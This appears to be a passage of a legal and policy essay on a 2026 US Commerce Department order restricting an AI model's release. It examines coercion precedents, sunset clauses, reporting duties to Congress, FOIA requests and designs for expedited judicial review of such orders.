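Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon was similar to that of GPT-5.6. On 28 October, Google's chief AI architect announced the model as the company's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It went first to a group of cyber defenders, and Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing, according to a listing in the software directory TrustList (*Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), 13 days after the announcement, the same interval as for GPT-5.6.

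None of these accounts mentions a government request to Google, so the case is ambiguous. Google may have adopted a custom that started under pressure, or it may have thought that defenders should get a strong hacking model before attackers do. Anthropic reasoned that way in April, before any order.

Such a custom can also restrain officials. If two large developers hold back a model for about two weeks, a third can object when officials ask for two months. A company can likewise cite the executive order's 30-day limit, even though it couldn't enforce that limit in court.

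In November Commerce used a published rule instead of a letter. BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule took effect on 19 November, before the agency had considered public comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires, among other things, a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

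The November rule concerns chips and chipmaking, so it would not have covered a person who sends questions to Fable 5. It still slightly weakens the legal theory behind the June order. Commerce dealt with remote computing by restricting what a data centre may do with the chips, and it would have had less need to do so if remote use were already an export. Commerce could answer that chips and models raise different issues, and that it wrote a rule because this restriction covers many companies at once. The rule gives companies a text they can read and dispute, while model developers still have only the June letter, its withdrawal and what officials have said about them.

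### Suing over a request

If OpenAI or its customers had wanted to challenge the GPT-5.6 request, they would have had trouble identifying an action for a court to set aside. The APA generally lets courts review only final agency action, and a request on its own has no legal consequences. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge an order to restore wetland on their land because ignoring it exposed them to heavy daily fines. OpenAI would have owed no fines for ignoring the White House. The government would also have cited its own statement that no permission was required.

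The plaintiff's best answer would be that the request was a disguised order. But export powers belong to Commerce and the request came from two White House offices, so the plaintiff would have to link Commerce to the request, perhaps through Altman's conversation with Lutnick. Citing ECRA's exemption from the APA would be awkward for the government, because it would have to admit that export powers backed the request.

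Another route is a First Amendment claim, which does not require final agency action. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors, listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, but a distributor withdrew the listed titles. The publishers sued and won. The Court reasoned that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The case is encouraging for customers because the publishers who sued had not received the letters themselves.

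*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, had told insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the group. All nine justices held that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. To decide whether a message is coercive, courts consider its wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

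On that test, the GPT-5.6 request has one feature of coercion and lacks others. Lutnick clearly had the power to restrict the model and had just used that power on a competitor. But OpenAI called its decision voluntary, the public accounts describe no explicit threat, and officials spoke of testing and security. Both precedents also protect speech from officials who dislike its message. The government would argue that its concern was what GPT-5.6 could do, not any view the model might express.

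*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would be a further obstacle for a customer. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Six justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The platforms had moderated such posts before the officials contacted them and had their own reasons to continue, so the plaintiffs had to link particular removals to particular pressure. They also had to show that the same thing would probably happen to them again. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have to show that OpenAI would otherwise have released it sooner. OpenAI's statement that it limited the release at the government's request would support that claim. Its earlier cooperation with officials would weaken the customer's case, as would the fact that the wait ended after 13 days.

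The more reasons a company has to cooperate, the harder it is to prove that officials forced it to, even if they did. The evidence that casts doubt on the June order's influence would therefore also weaken a lawsuit. OpenAI, the party best able to prove coercion, chose to cooperate.

### Criticism and the case for negotiating

The June order may have made officials more cautious as well as more confident. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to the Cato Institute commentary, the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike, so Commerce should have written to every developer with a comparable model if hacking abilities were the real concern. By early December, no second letter to a model developer had become public, and Anthropic had since released Fable 5.2.

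The absence of further orders is hard to interpret. "Is informed" letters are private, and the public learned of the June one because Anthropic announced it. Officials also have less need for letters if companies agree to requests. A year with only one order could mean that the threat of another is working or that officials have abandoned it. It would be easier to tell which if a developer openly refused a request and launched its model anyway, but none is known to have done so since June.

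The strongest objection is that Anthropic may have done better by negotiating than it would have in court. HSF Kramer's lawyers advise other companies to consider negotiating too, because it may bring faster and more favourable results than litigation. Anthropic had its models back in 18 days, in return for commitments most of which it said it supported. A lawsuit might also have hurt the whole industry. Under the strict test that applies outside the APA, a judge could have upheld the order without deciding that Commerce had the better reading of the law. Officials could then have cited a judicial precedent, leaving developers worse off than they are with an untested letter. Anthropic's defeat in the D.C. Circuit in September shows that this risk was serious.

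When many companies follow advice like this, each one that negotiates avoids a bad ruling but also leaves the next company without a good one, and officials can then make further requests under the same uncertainty. The negotiations also settle matters for customers who take no part in them. Spencer Fane's lawyers now suggest that customers ask AI suppliers to promise to notify them of any pending or threatened export restrictions. They also suggest writing contracts that cover a shutdown of a few weeks, which is more serious than an ordinary outage but not serious enough to end the contract.

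HSF Kramer's lawyers noticed that Anthropic also updated its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. If the company can soon tell foreign users from American ones, a second order could leave Americans online. That would reduce the harm, but it would also make the order easier to issue, because fewer American customers and voters would complain. Those who lost access would mainly be foreigners abroad, who have the weakest claims in a US court.

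## Sunset clauses and mandatory reporting

No statute required Commerce to end the June order by a particular date, and probably none required it to explain the order to Congress. Critics of emergency government have long proposed sunset clauses, which set such a date, and reporting duties, which make officials tell Congress or the public what they did and why. Neither depends on a plaintiff, so both seem well suited to orders that end before a court can rule. But a short sunset can make it harder to get a ruling, and a report is useful only if somebody acts on it.

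### Four views of emergency power

The best-known argument for deadlines comes from *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ackerman feared that politicians eager to calm the public would restrict liberties permanently, and that judges ruling in a panic would approve, leaving precedents that outlived the crisis. He did not think that terrorists could destroy a Western democracy.

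Ackerman would let the executive act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months by a simple majority, but later extensions would need 60% of the votes, then 70%, then 80%, so a modest minority could eventually end it. He drew partly on the Roman Republic, where a dictator's term lasted at most six months and could not be renewed. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none broke the rule. In Israel, by contrast, an emergency lasts at most a year but parliament can renew it indefinitely by simple majority, and the country had been under a state of emergency since its founding.

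Oren Gross proposed in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials who think they must break the law should do so openly and let the public decide afterwards whether to excuse them. Legislators could indemnify them, or a jury could convict them. The law would stay unchanged, so the illegal act would set no precedent. Ackerman replied that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up panic to keep their freedom. Contrary to Gross's proposal, Lutnick claimed ordinary statutory authority in a private letter, so there was no admitted illegality for Congress to forgive or punish.

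*The Executive Unbound* (2010), by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argues that legislators and judges know too little and act too late to restrain a modern president, and that public opinion is the main restraint. The June order partly supports this view, since Commerce withdrew it after 18 days amid criticism from customers, security executives and members of both parties. But public opinion can restrain only what the public knows about, and the public learned of the letter because Anthropic announced it. Vermeule's *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011) criticises Ackerman's scheme, arguing that legislators too weak or frightened to end an emergency are unlikely to adopt strict rules for ending one.

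David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), argued that governments should stay within the law even in emergencies, if necessary through new institutions such as tribunals that can examine secret evidence. He warned against legal "black holes", where no law applies, and "grey holes", where a court will hear a case but the legal limits are too weak to matter. He thought grey holes were worse because they make unrestrained power look lawful. Review of export orders under the "plainly wrong" standard comes close to a grey hole. Tribe and Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), likewise objected to talk of leaving the Constitution behind in emergencies.

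### What happens when a deadline arrives

A sunset clause can set an expiry date for the statute that grants a power or for each order that officials issue under it. The clause is a stronger limit when renewal requires a new act of Congress, which is hard to pass, than when the official who issued the order can renew it with a signature.

The most evidence on sunset clauses comes from counter-terrorism laws, which legislators have usually renewed. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new deadlines. The British government's power to impose control orders, a form of house arrest for terrorism suspects, lapsed each year unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament did so every year from 2006 until a milder system replaced the orders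 in 2011. Emily Berman, in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), concluded that such deadlines had done little to make Congress reassess the powers.

Legislatures do not always renew expiring powers unchanged. In 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending preventive arrest and compulsory questioning of witnesses, though Parliament restored both powers in 2013. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records when the PATRIOT Act provision used to justify it came up for renewal. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed the programme two years earlier. Congress had extended the same provision in 2011, when most members and the public knew much less about how the government used it.

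The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has an even weaker record. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice renewing it, and every President since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. The act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but neither house held such a vote until 2019. Congress could originally end an emergency without the President's consent. As Farrier explains, the Supreme Court removed that power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. It fell short in 2019. President Trump declared ten new emergencies in 2025. The Senate voted narrowly to end two of them that year, but House leaders blocked a similar vote until February 2026.

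The first peacetime export control statute, from 1949, was due to lapse in 1951, but Congress renewed it largely unchanged for almost twenty years, according to Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Its successor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired in 2001. The President then declared a national emergency and kept the controls running under the sanctions statute, using a power he could renew by himself. This lasted 17 years, until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in 2018, which has no expiry date.

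A lapse matters more when the government has no substitute for the expired law. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the watchdog group's lawsuit over AI records, describes a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has extended them twice since. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that appears to depend on them, and a senior official admitted that without another extension the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". The President could not replace the protections by declaring an emergency, so the deadline gave Congress influence. Even so, the Senate passed the next extension in August as part of a bill to keep the government funded, which left little room to debate how the clearinghouse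 worked.

### A 14-day limit on the June order

Suppose ECRA made emergency restrictions on AI models expire after 14 days unless the Commerce Secretary renewed them in writing. The letter reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June, so without a renewal its restriction would have expired on Friday 26 June.

Legion sued on 23 June and would have had three days to get a ruling. Anthropic would have had only 11 days even if it had sued on Monday 15 June. Judge Lin took 17 days to grant the preliminary injunction in March, so only a restraining order could have come in time.

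A 14-day limit would have given Legion less time, and the order's expiry would have moved the burden of proof from Commerce to Legion, because an order that runs out does not count as voluntary cessation. Customers would also have got their models back four days earlier if Lutnick had not renewed the order.

He might well have renewed it for Fable 5. On the afternoon of 26 June he let a limited group use Mythos 5 again, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic "has worked with the U.S. government to address risks" associated with both models. Fable 5 stayed offline for the general public. If the order had been about to expire, he would have had to sign a second one that day to keep it offline, and state which risks remained. That second order would have helped a plaintiff, because a judge could have compared its reasons with the evidence and treated the renewal as some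 evidence that a third order was possible.

A second 14-day term would have ended on 10 July, the same day a judge working at Judge Lin's pace would have ruled on Legion's request for an injunction. Legion could not have counted on even one renewal, and Commerce would have known that letting the order lapse would probably end the case.

A longer limit, such as six months, would give a judge time for a preliminary injunction and perhaps a final ruling. But Fable 5's successor arrived after five months, so officials could have kept the model off the market for its whole useful life without renewing the order. No single length both protects customers from a long shutdown and gives courts time to rule, unless courts move faster or are willing to rule after the order ends.

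Making orders harder to renew would help more than changing their length. Ackerman's rising majorities would not work here because Congress could hardly vote on individual models every two weeks, but stricter requirements for each renewal might. For instance, the Commerce Secretary could act alone for 14 days, would then need the written agreement of the Defense and Energy Secretaries for another 30, and after that would have to publish a rule. The statute would also have to forbid officials from letting an order lapse and issuing a new one on the same facts. The judge in the Louisiana prison case did something similar, replacing an expired injunction with another the next day.

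Officials would object that a fixed end date weakens their position in negotiations. Anthropic trained a new classifier and made security commitments while its models were offline, but a company that knows a restriction will end in two weeks may prefer to wait. This objection is fair if the limit cannot be renewed, but less persuasive if it can, because an unresolved danger would be a good reason to renew it.

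### Commerce's own model for short orders

Commerce already issues time-limited emergency orders called temporary denial orders, which suspend a person's or company's right to take part in exports covered by the regulations. Under 15 C.F.R. § 766.24, BIS can obtain one without first hearing from the target if it shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts at most 180 days, and BIS must publish it in the Federal Register. BIS must request any renewal in writing at least 20 days before the order expires, and the target can oppose it.

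The target can also appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the executive branch. The judge has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS then has five more to make the final decision. If such an appeal had been available to Anthropic and it had filed one on 15 June, the recommendation would have been due on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the order, and the final decision on 8 July, which would have been slightly too late.

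This review is also not fully independent, because the head of the bureau that asked for the order makes the final decision. The 1979 act allowed a further appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 15 days. Congress repealed that act when it passed ECRA, and the section of ECRA that mentions temporary denial orders provides no such appeal. Renewal can become routine here too. BIS issued an order against the Iranian airline Mahan Air in March 2008 and was still renewing it more than 15 years later.

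BIS probably could not have used a temporary denial order against Anthropic in June. No licence requirement covered Fable 5 until the letter created one, so there was no violation to prevent. As a result, a company that officials suspect of breaking export law gets a published order, an end date and an appeal with deadlines, while Anthropic, which nobody had accused of breaking it, got a private letter with no end date. The lack of safeguards matters more when a letter takes a whole product offline than when it blocks a few sales to particular customers.

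Congress could apply the same safeguards to any letter that stops a model's general release. Publication would be the most valuable, because customers could read the letter and decide whether to sue, and developers would have to guess less about what caused it.

### What to report, to whom and when

Congress recently strengthened one reporting duty under ECRA, but the new report would not have covered the June order. The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act (2025) requires Commerce to report on export licence applications every year, with the first report due in August 2026. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the report covers only applications whose recipient is both in a country under a US arms embargo and on one of two government lists. A letter to an American company about all its foreign users would not appear in the report unless somebody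 applied for a licence to serve a listed recipient. An annual report would also often come long after an order had ended. Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* adds that Congress could already have requested everything the law provides, so the law only saves members from having to ask.

Two older statutes are better models. The table sets out their main duties beside a possible duty for orders against AI models.

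| | National Emergencies Act | War Powers Resolution | Possible duty for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Immediately after the President declares an emergency | Within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities | Within 48 hours of the order |
| Contents | The legal powers used, the orders issued and, later, the costs | The circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration | The order, its legal basis, the evidence and who tested it, the alternatives considered, and the conditions for lifting it |
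| Recipients | Congress, with the declaration also in the Federal Register | The leaders of both houses | The House and Senate committees that oversee export controls, and the affected company; the public gets an edited version |
| Later reports | Costs, every six months | At least every six months | At each renewal, and within 30 days of withdrawal |

The report on withdrawal matters most for short orders. It should state why officials lifted the restriction and what the company promised in return. In June the public learned of Anthropic's commitments from press accounts of Lutnick's letter and from the company's own list, and the two differed.

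The War Powers Resolution also shows how officials avoid a reporting duty that has consequences. Once a President reports under one clause, he has 60 days to obtain approval from Congress or withdraw the forces. Presidents have sent Congress more than 130 reports since 1973, but only one cited that clause, and it concerned a rescue operation in 1975 that was already over. Presidents mostly described the others as "consistent with" the resolution. If a report on an AI order started a 14-day clock, officials would have a reason to send a request instead of an order.

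A reporting duty limited to binding orders would therefore miss much of what has happened since June, including the GPT-5.6 request and the request to keep new models from British testers. The duty should also cover any request from the White House, or from an agency able to restrict a model, to delay, limit or withdraw it. The definition cannot be much broader, because developers and government testers constantly exchange technical findings. A duty to report every conversation would overwhelm Congress with reports and make both sides more guarded.

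The need for secrecy is a more serious objection, since a report that describes a bypass before the developer fixes it would help attackers. The committees could receive the technical evidence in a classified annex, while the public version gave the legal basis, the duration and the agencies involved. Publishing those facts about the June order would not have revealed how to get past Fable 5's classifiers.

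### What Congress learned about the June order

A 48-hour duty would have put the June letter before the committees by Sunday 14 June, two days before Bloomberg published it. Instead, four members of Congress had to write to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. They asked when officials had first raised their concerns, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, shown it the evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who would decide whether to restore access, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters. They offered to discuss the matter in a classified meeting. Most of these questions match items in the table's last column, so officials under a reporting duty would have answered them without being asked.

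Some answers came at a House hearing on BIS's budget in mid-July, about two weeks after the order had ended. According to S&P Global, Kessler defended the lack of an interagency review by saying that "is informed" letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review licence applications.

That explanation did not answer the four members, who had asked about a different process, the one ECRA requires before Commerce identifies a technology as "emerging". In court, a plaintiff could have pointed out the difference and asked for a ruling on it. At a hearing, each member has a few minutes, and the next one usually raises something else.

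Kessler also told members that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When they asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the same centre had praised its original safeguards, and a member who had the evaluation could have asked Kessler to reconcile his statement with that praise.

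The hearing gave Congress influence that judges lack. BIS was asking to raise its enforcement budget by 147%, to $301 million, and legislators could make some of the money conditional on better reporting. Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. But Congress can use its influence over the budget only if a majority wants to, and Republican members may hesitate to restrict an administration of their own party.

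### The request for records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives agencies 20 working days to respond to a public request for records, but they often take much longer. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and an average of 171 days for the Education Department to complete a simple one. Judge Lin also took 171 days to bring Anthropic's case from complaint to final judgment. Commerce estimated that it would need almost three years to process a request for Lutnick's official schedule, according to Public Citizen's *American Economic Liberties Project v. Department of Commerce*.

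On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies, including BIS, for the text of the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models, its participants' names and its legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, but not for the evidence behind the June order. BIS had not acknowledged the request when Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, according to a declaration by Protect Democracy (2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) shows that Arthur Rothrock, the chief executive of Legion, also filed a declaration supporting the suit. Legion's own case had ended without a ruling, but he could still help to find out what rules the government was applying.

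The group argued the records would lose their value within weeks, because officials would apply the framework to each new model before the public could see it. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October, 84 days after the original request, the government said it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). It said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also invoked commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential deliberations.

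The national-security claim seems inconsistent with what officials said in August. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the White House acknowledged then that the framework was not classified, and the national-security exemption covers only classified information. An agency can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but it must justify doing so. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

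The government refused to release the records, but it had to list what it withheld. The list shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government pointed only to a draft executive order from May for the scheme's legal authority, which suggests that it had no separate document identifying a statute. The other 28 records, dated from 25 June, are messages telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" the government had cleared for early access to a model. The first came a day after OpenAI told its staff about the GPT-5.6 request. This is more consistent with reports that OpenAI's early customers needed government clearance than with OpenAI's statement that it had merely shared their names.

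A FOIA suit also does not depend on an order staying in force. The plaintiff's injury is the missing record, so the case remains live until the agency releases the record or a judge rules that the agency may withhold it. Someone could still request the tests and emails behind the June letter and, if Commerce refused, sue long after Lutnick had withdrawn the letter. The judge could read the documents in private and order their release, but would decide only whether the public may see them, not whether the order was lawful.

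### How reports could help a court

Mandatory reports can cover many government actions that never reach a judge. They do not depend on a company being willing to sue its regulator, they can include informal requests, and they remain due after an order ends. A court mainly sees evidence about the parties before it, but a report can describe the treatment of every developer, so Congress could see whether Commerce had applied the same standard to Anthropic and its competitors.

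A report does not restore access to a model or establish that officials lacked the power to restrict it. Even if Commerce had reported promptly and fully in June, its reading of "export" would still be unsettled. A court can suspend an order and reject the government's interpretation. Congress could also reject the interpretation, but only by passing a law, probably over the President's veto.

Reporting could help most where plaintiffs now lack proof. Because "is informed" letters are private, nobody outside the government can be sure how many Commerce has sent to model developers. If Commerce had to report each letter, with an edited version for the public, a plaintiff could use the number of letters, their recipients and their legal bases to argue that it should expect another order. A series of similar letters to the same developer would be strong evidence of recurrence. If a year of reports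 showed no similar letters, that would help Commerce get the case dismissed and give other developers a better reason to think that the June order was an isolated event.

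## Expedited review

In expedited review, a court gives its ordinary final ruling on a shortened timetable. Emergency relief, such as a preliminary injunction, only suspends an order while the case continues. Congress sometimes sets special rules to speed up court or agency decisions in one type of case. In June, a court would have had to rule within about two weeks to settle whether remote use of a model is an export.

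A court can refuse to suspend a government action but still agree to hear the case quickly. The D.C. Circuit did this on 8 April 2026, when it declined to suspend Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The judges thought that Anthropic had raised serious objections and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they wrote that "substantial expedition is warranted" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court gave each side two weeks for its main brief and Anthropic one more week to reply, and scheduled oral argument for 19 May (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

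The argument took place 41 days after that order, but the ruling took another 129 days. The extra briefs that both sides filed after the argument explain some of the delay. But the judges had set deadlines only for the lawyers, so expediting the case did not guarantee a quick ruling.

### Four existing timetables

Congress wrote special review rules into its 2024 law against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The law forbade app stores and hosting companies to carry the app unless ByteDance sold it. Anyone challenging the law had to start in an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. This was unusual because cases normally reach an appeals court only after a trial court or an agency has dealt with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of TikTok Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications* (2024). Plaintiffs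 had 165 days to challenge the law and 90 days to challenge any action under it, according to BillSponsor's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*.

The law set no deadline for the judges, but they had to hurry because the ban would start on 19 January 2025, 270 days after President Biden signed the law. TikTok's *Petition for Review of Constitutionality* (2024) reached the D.C. Circuit on 7 May. The court heard argument on 16 September and upheld the law on 6 December in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). TikTok went to the Supreme Court on 16 December. The justices took the case two days later, heard argument on 10 January and upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland* (2025) on 17 January, two days before the ban began.

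In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the company sued. In February 2021 the D.C. Circuit paused the case so that the Biden administration could review the order and negotiate. The talks stalled, Congress passed the 2024 law, and the earlier case ended without a final ruling. The 2024 timetable worked because Congress gave the courts nine months before anyone had to comply. An emergency order takes effect at once and leaves no such period.

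Aviation law is closer to the situation in June. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate with immediate effect if it finds an emergency. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review that finding, and the board must answer within five days. If the board finds no emergency, it suspends the order, and the holder can fly while the appeal continues. The board has 60 days to decide the appeal, and the loser can then go to a federal appeals court.

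The five-day review is fast partly because a single administrative law judge conducts it and must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true. A pilot who disputes those allegations has to wait for the full appeal. Under the same rule, a judge reviewing the June order would have had to assume that Commerce's account of the bypass was true.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can suspend sales of a dangerous pesticide before holding a hearing. The manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which must begin within five days of the request. The hearing officer then has ten days to recommend findings, and the head of the agency has seven more to decide. Meanwhile, the manufacturer can ask a federal trial judge to pause the suspension, but can argue only that it was arbitrary or broke the required procedure. Customers can sue too, but only with the manufacturer's consent. Under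 such a rule, Legion would have needed Anthropic's consent.

In 1979 the EPA suspended several uses of 2,4,5-T, a weedkiller that had been an ingredient of Agent Orange. Dow Chemical, which made it, asked a judge in Michigan to pause the suspension. Dow got a quick ruling, about six weeks after the EPA's order, but lost. The judge wrote that he would not have issued the order himself on the agency's evidence, but he could decide only whether the agency had acted unreasonably. Similarly, a fast ruling on an export order would mean little if the judge could decide only whether Commerce was plainly wrong.

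The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 created the Emergency Court of Appeals to hear only challenges to wartime price controls, with judges drawn from other federal courts. A business that objected to a maximum price had 60 days to protest to the Price Administrator and, if he rejected the protest, 30 days to sue in the new court. No other court below the Supreme Court could rule on whether a price regulation was valid. Congress also barred the new court from suspending a regulation while a case was under way, so businesses could not get emergency relief.

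Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts meat dealer, missed the deadline to protest the maximum price for beef. When prosecutors charged him with selling above it, the trial judge would not let him argue that the price was unlawful. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3 because he had been given a fair chance to challenge the price and had not used it. Giving one court exclusive jurisdiction and setting a short deadline can therefore hurt people who learn of an order late or cannot afford to sue quickly. Congress loosened the 60-day limit later that year.

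### The June order on a faster clock

The table applies these timetables to the June order. The first date column assumes somebody sued on 12 June, the day Commerce sent the letter, and the second uses 23 June, the day Legion sued. The pesticide row assumes a one-day hearing.

| Procedure | Days | Started 12 June | Started 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation board: was there an emergency? | 5 | 17 June | 28 June |
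| Anthropic's California suit: preliminary injunction | 17 | 29 June | 10 July |
| EPA: final decision on a suspension | 22 | 4 July | 15 July |
| TikTok: Supreme Court stage only | 32 | 14 July | 25 July |
| Aviation board: final decision | 60 | 11 August | 22 August |
| Anthropic's California suit: final judgment | 171 | 30 November | 11 December |
| Anthropic's Washington suit: final judgment | 200 | 29 December | 9 January 2027 |

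Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. None of these procedures would have produced a final ruling by then, even for a plaintiff who sued on the first day. Only the two provisional steps at the top would have been quick enough, and the injunction might still have come too late. If the judge had delayed its effect by a week, as Judge Lin did in March, customers would not have regained access until 6 July.

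Legion's delay in suing mattered as much as delay in court. It filed on the eleventh day of an 18-day order, which left a judge only seven days. Anthropic had asked for emergency relief with its complaint in March, but Legion said only that it would seek an injunction, so even 10 July was an optimistic estimate.

Legion was not unusually slow to sue. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures ten days after Hegseth announced them, and TikTok took 13 days to challenge a law that Congress had debated in public for weeks. Faster judges alone would not have solved the problem, because lawyers need time to find out what happened, choose a legal theory and collect evidence of harm. Anthropic won its injunction 17 days after it sued and 27 days after the announcement. At that pace, a challenge to the June order would have produced an injunction on 9 July.

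### A design for AI orders

Much of a possible design for expedited review already exists in proposals for export controls. Congress exempted these controls from the APA in 1949, partly because it expected them to be temporary. *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies make decisions, recommended repealing the exemption and sending all court challenges to the Federal Circuit. It also called for fuller written reasons, and for hearings to be held by a deadline after Commerce suspended an exporter's licence without notice. In 1990, Congress had passed a bill allowing limited court review of licensing decisions, but the President vetoed it. When Congress replaced the export control statute in 2018, it kept the exemption.

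A law on AI models could be narrower and require faster review. It would cover any order that takes a model out of general use before a hearing. The second table shows one possible timetable.

| Day | Step | Date for the June order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Commerce gives the developer its written reasons and publishes an edited version | 14 June |
| 3 | Commerce files the order and its evidence in court; developer and customers may join the case | 15 June |
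| 6 | The judge decides whether to suspend the order in the meantime | 18 June |
| 10 | Hearing on whether Commerce had the legal power | 22 June |
| 14 | Final ruling on legal power | 26 June |
| 45 | Final ruling on the evidence | 27 July |

The step on day 3 removes the delay in suing, because the government has to start the case. The developer would not have to decide whether to antagonise its regulator by suing, and its customers would not have to find the money for a lawsuit in the first week. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar rule for emergency wiretaps. The Attorney General can approve surveillance without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days or the surveillance has to stop.

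This arrangement has a constitutional weakness, because federal courts decide disputes and there might be no opposing party if the developer accepted the order. The surveillance court can hear the government alone because judges treat its work much like issuing search warrants, but a general order against a product is harder to compare to a warrant. Customers would therefore need an explicit right to join the case and oppose the order, a right Legion would probably have used.

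ACUS chose the Federal Circuit because it already handled trade and technology cases, and because a single court would interpret the law consistently. That choice suits licensing decisions that come with a written record, but appeals courts do not hear witnesses. In June, a judge might have wanted to question the Amazon researchers who found the bypass and the Commerce staff who tested the safeguards. A better process would start with a trial judge in Washington and give the D.C. Circuit a short deadline for any appeal.

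The law would also have to state clearly what the judge may do. When Anthropic went straight to the D.C. Circuit under the 2018 procurement law, government lawyers suggested that the court had no authority to suspend the exclusion, and the judges asked both sides whether they had jurisdiction. Congress had set a deadline for suing but left room to argue about the court's powers. A law on AI models should let the judge suspend the order and interpret the export statute without deferring to Commerce.

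Congress also needs a way to enforce the judge's deadline. The order could lapse on day 14 unless the judge has upheld Commerce's power or extended the deadline once, by up to a week, for a stated reason. In *Miller v. French* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a stricter law, which automatically suspends injunctions over prison conditions if the judge takes too long to reconsider them. The extension matters because a slow judge could otherwise let a dangerous model back on the market.

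### Haste and technical competence

Judges who have to rule quickly may get the law wrong. In the TikTok case, the justices wrote that new technology called for caution, and that the "expedited time" they had been given called for even more. They confined their ruling to the facts before them. In a separate opinion, which Libertarian Guide's *Speaking with and in Favor of a Foreign Adversary Is One Thing* reprints, Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Court had had "a fortnight" to resolve a major dispute and called his own observations tentative. The D.C. Circuit had already spent seven months on the case.

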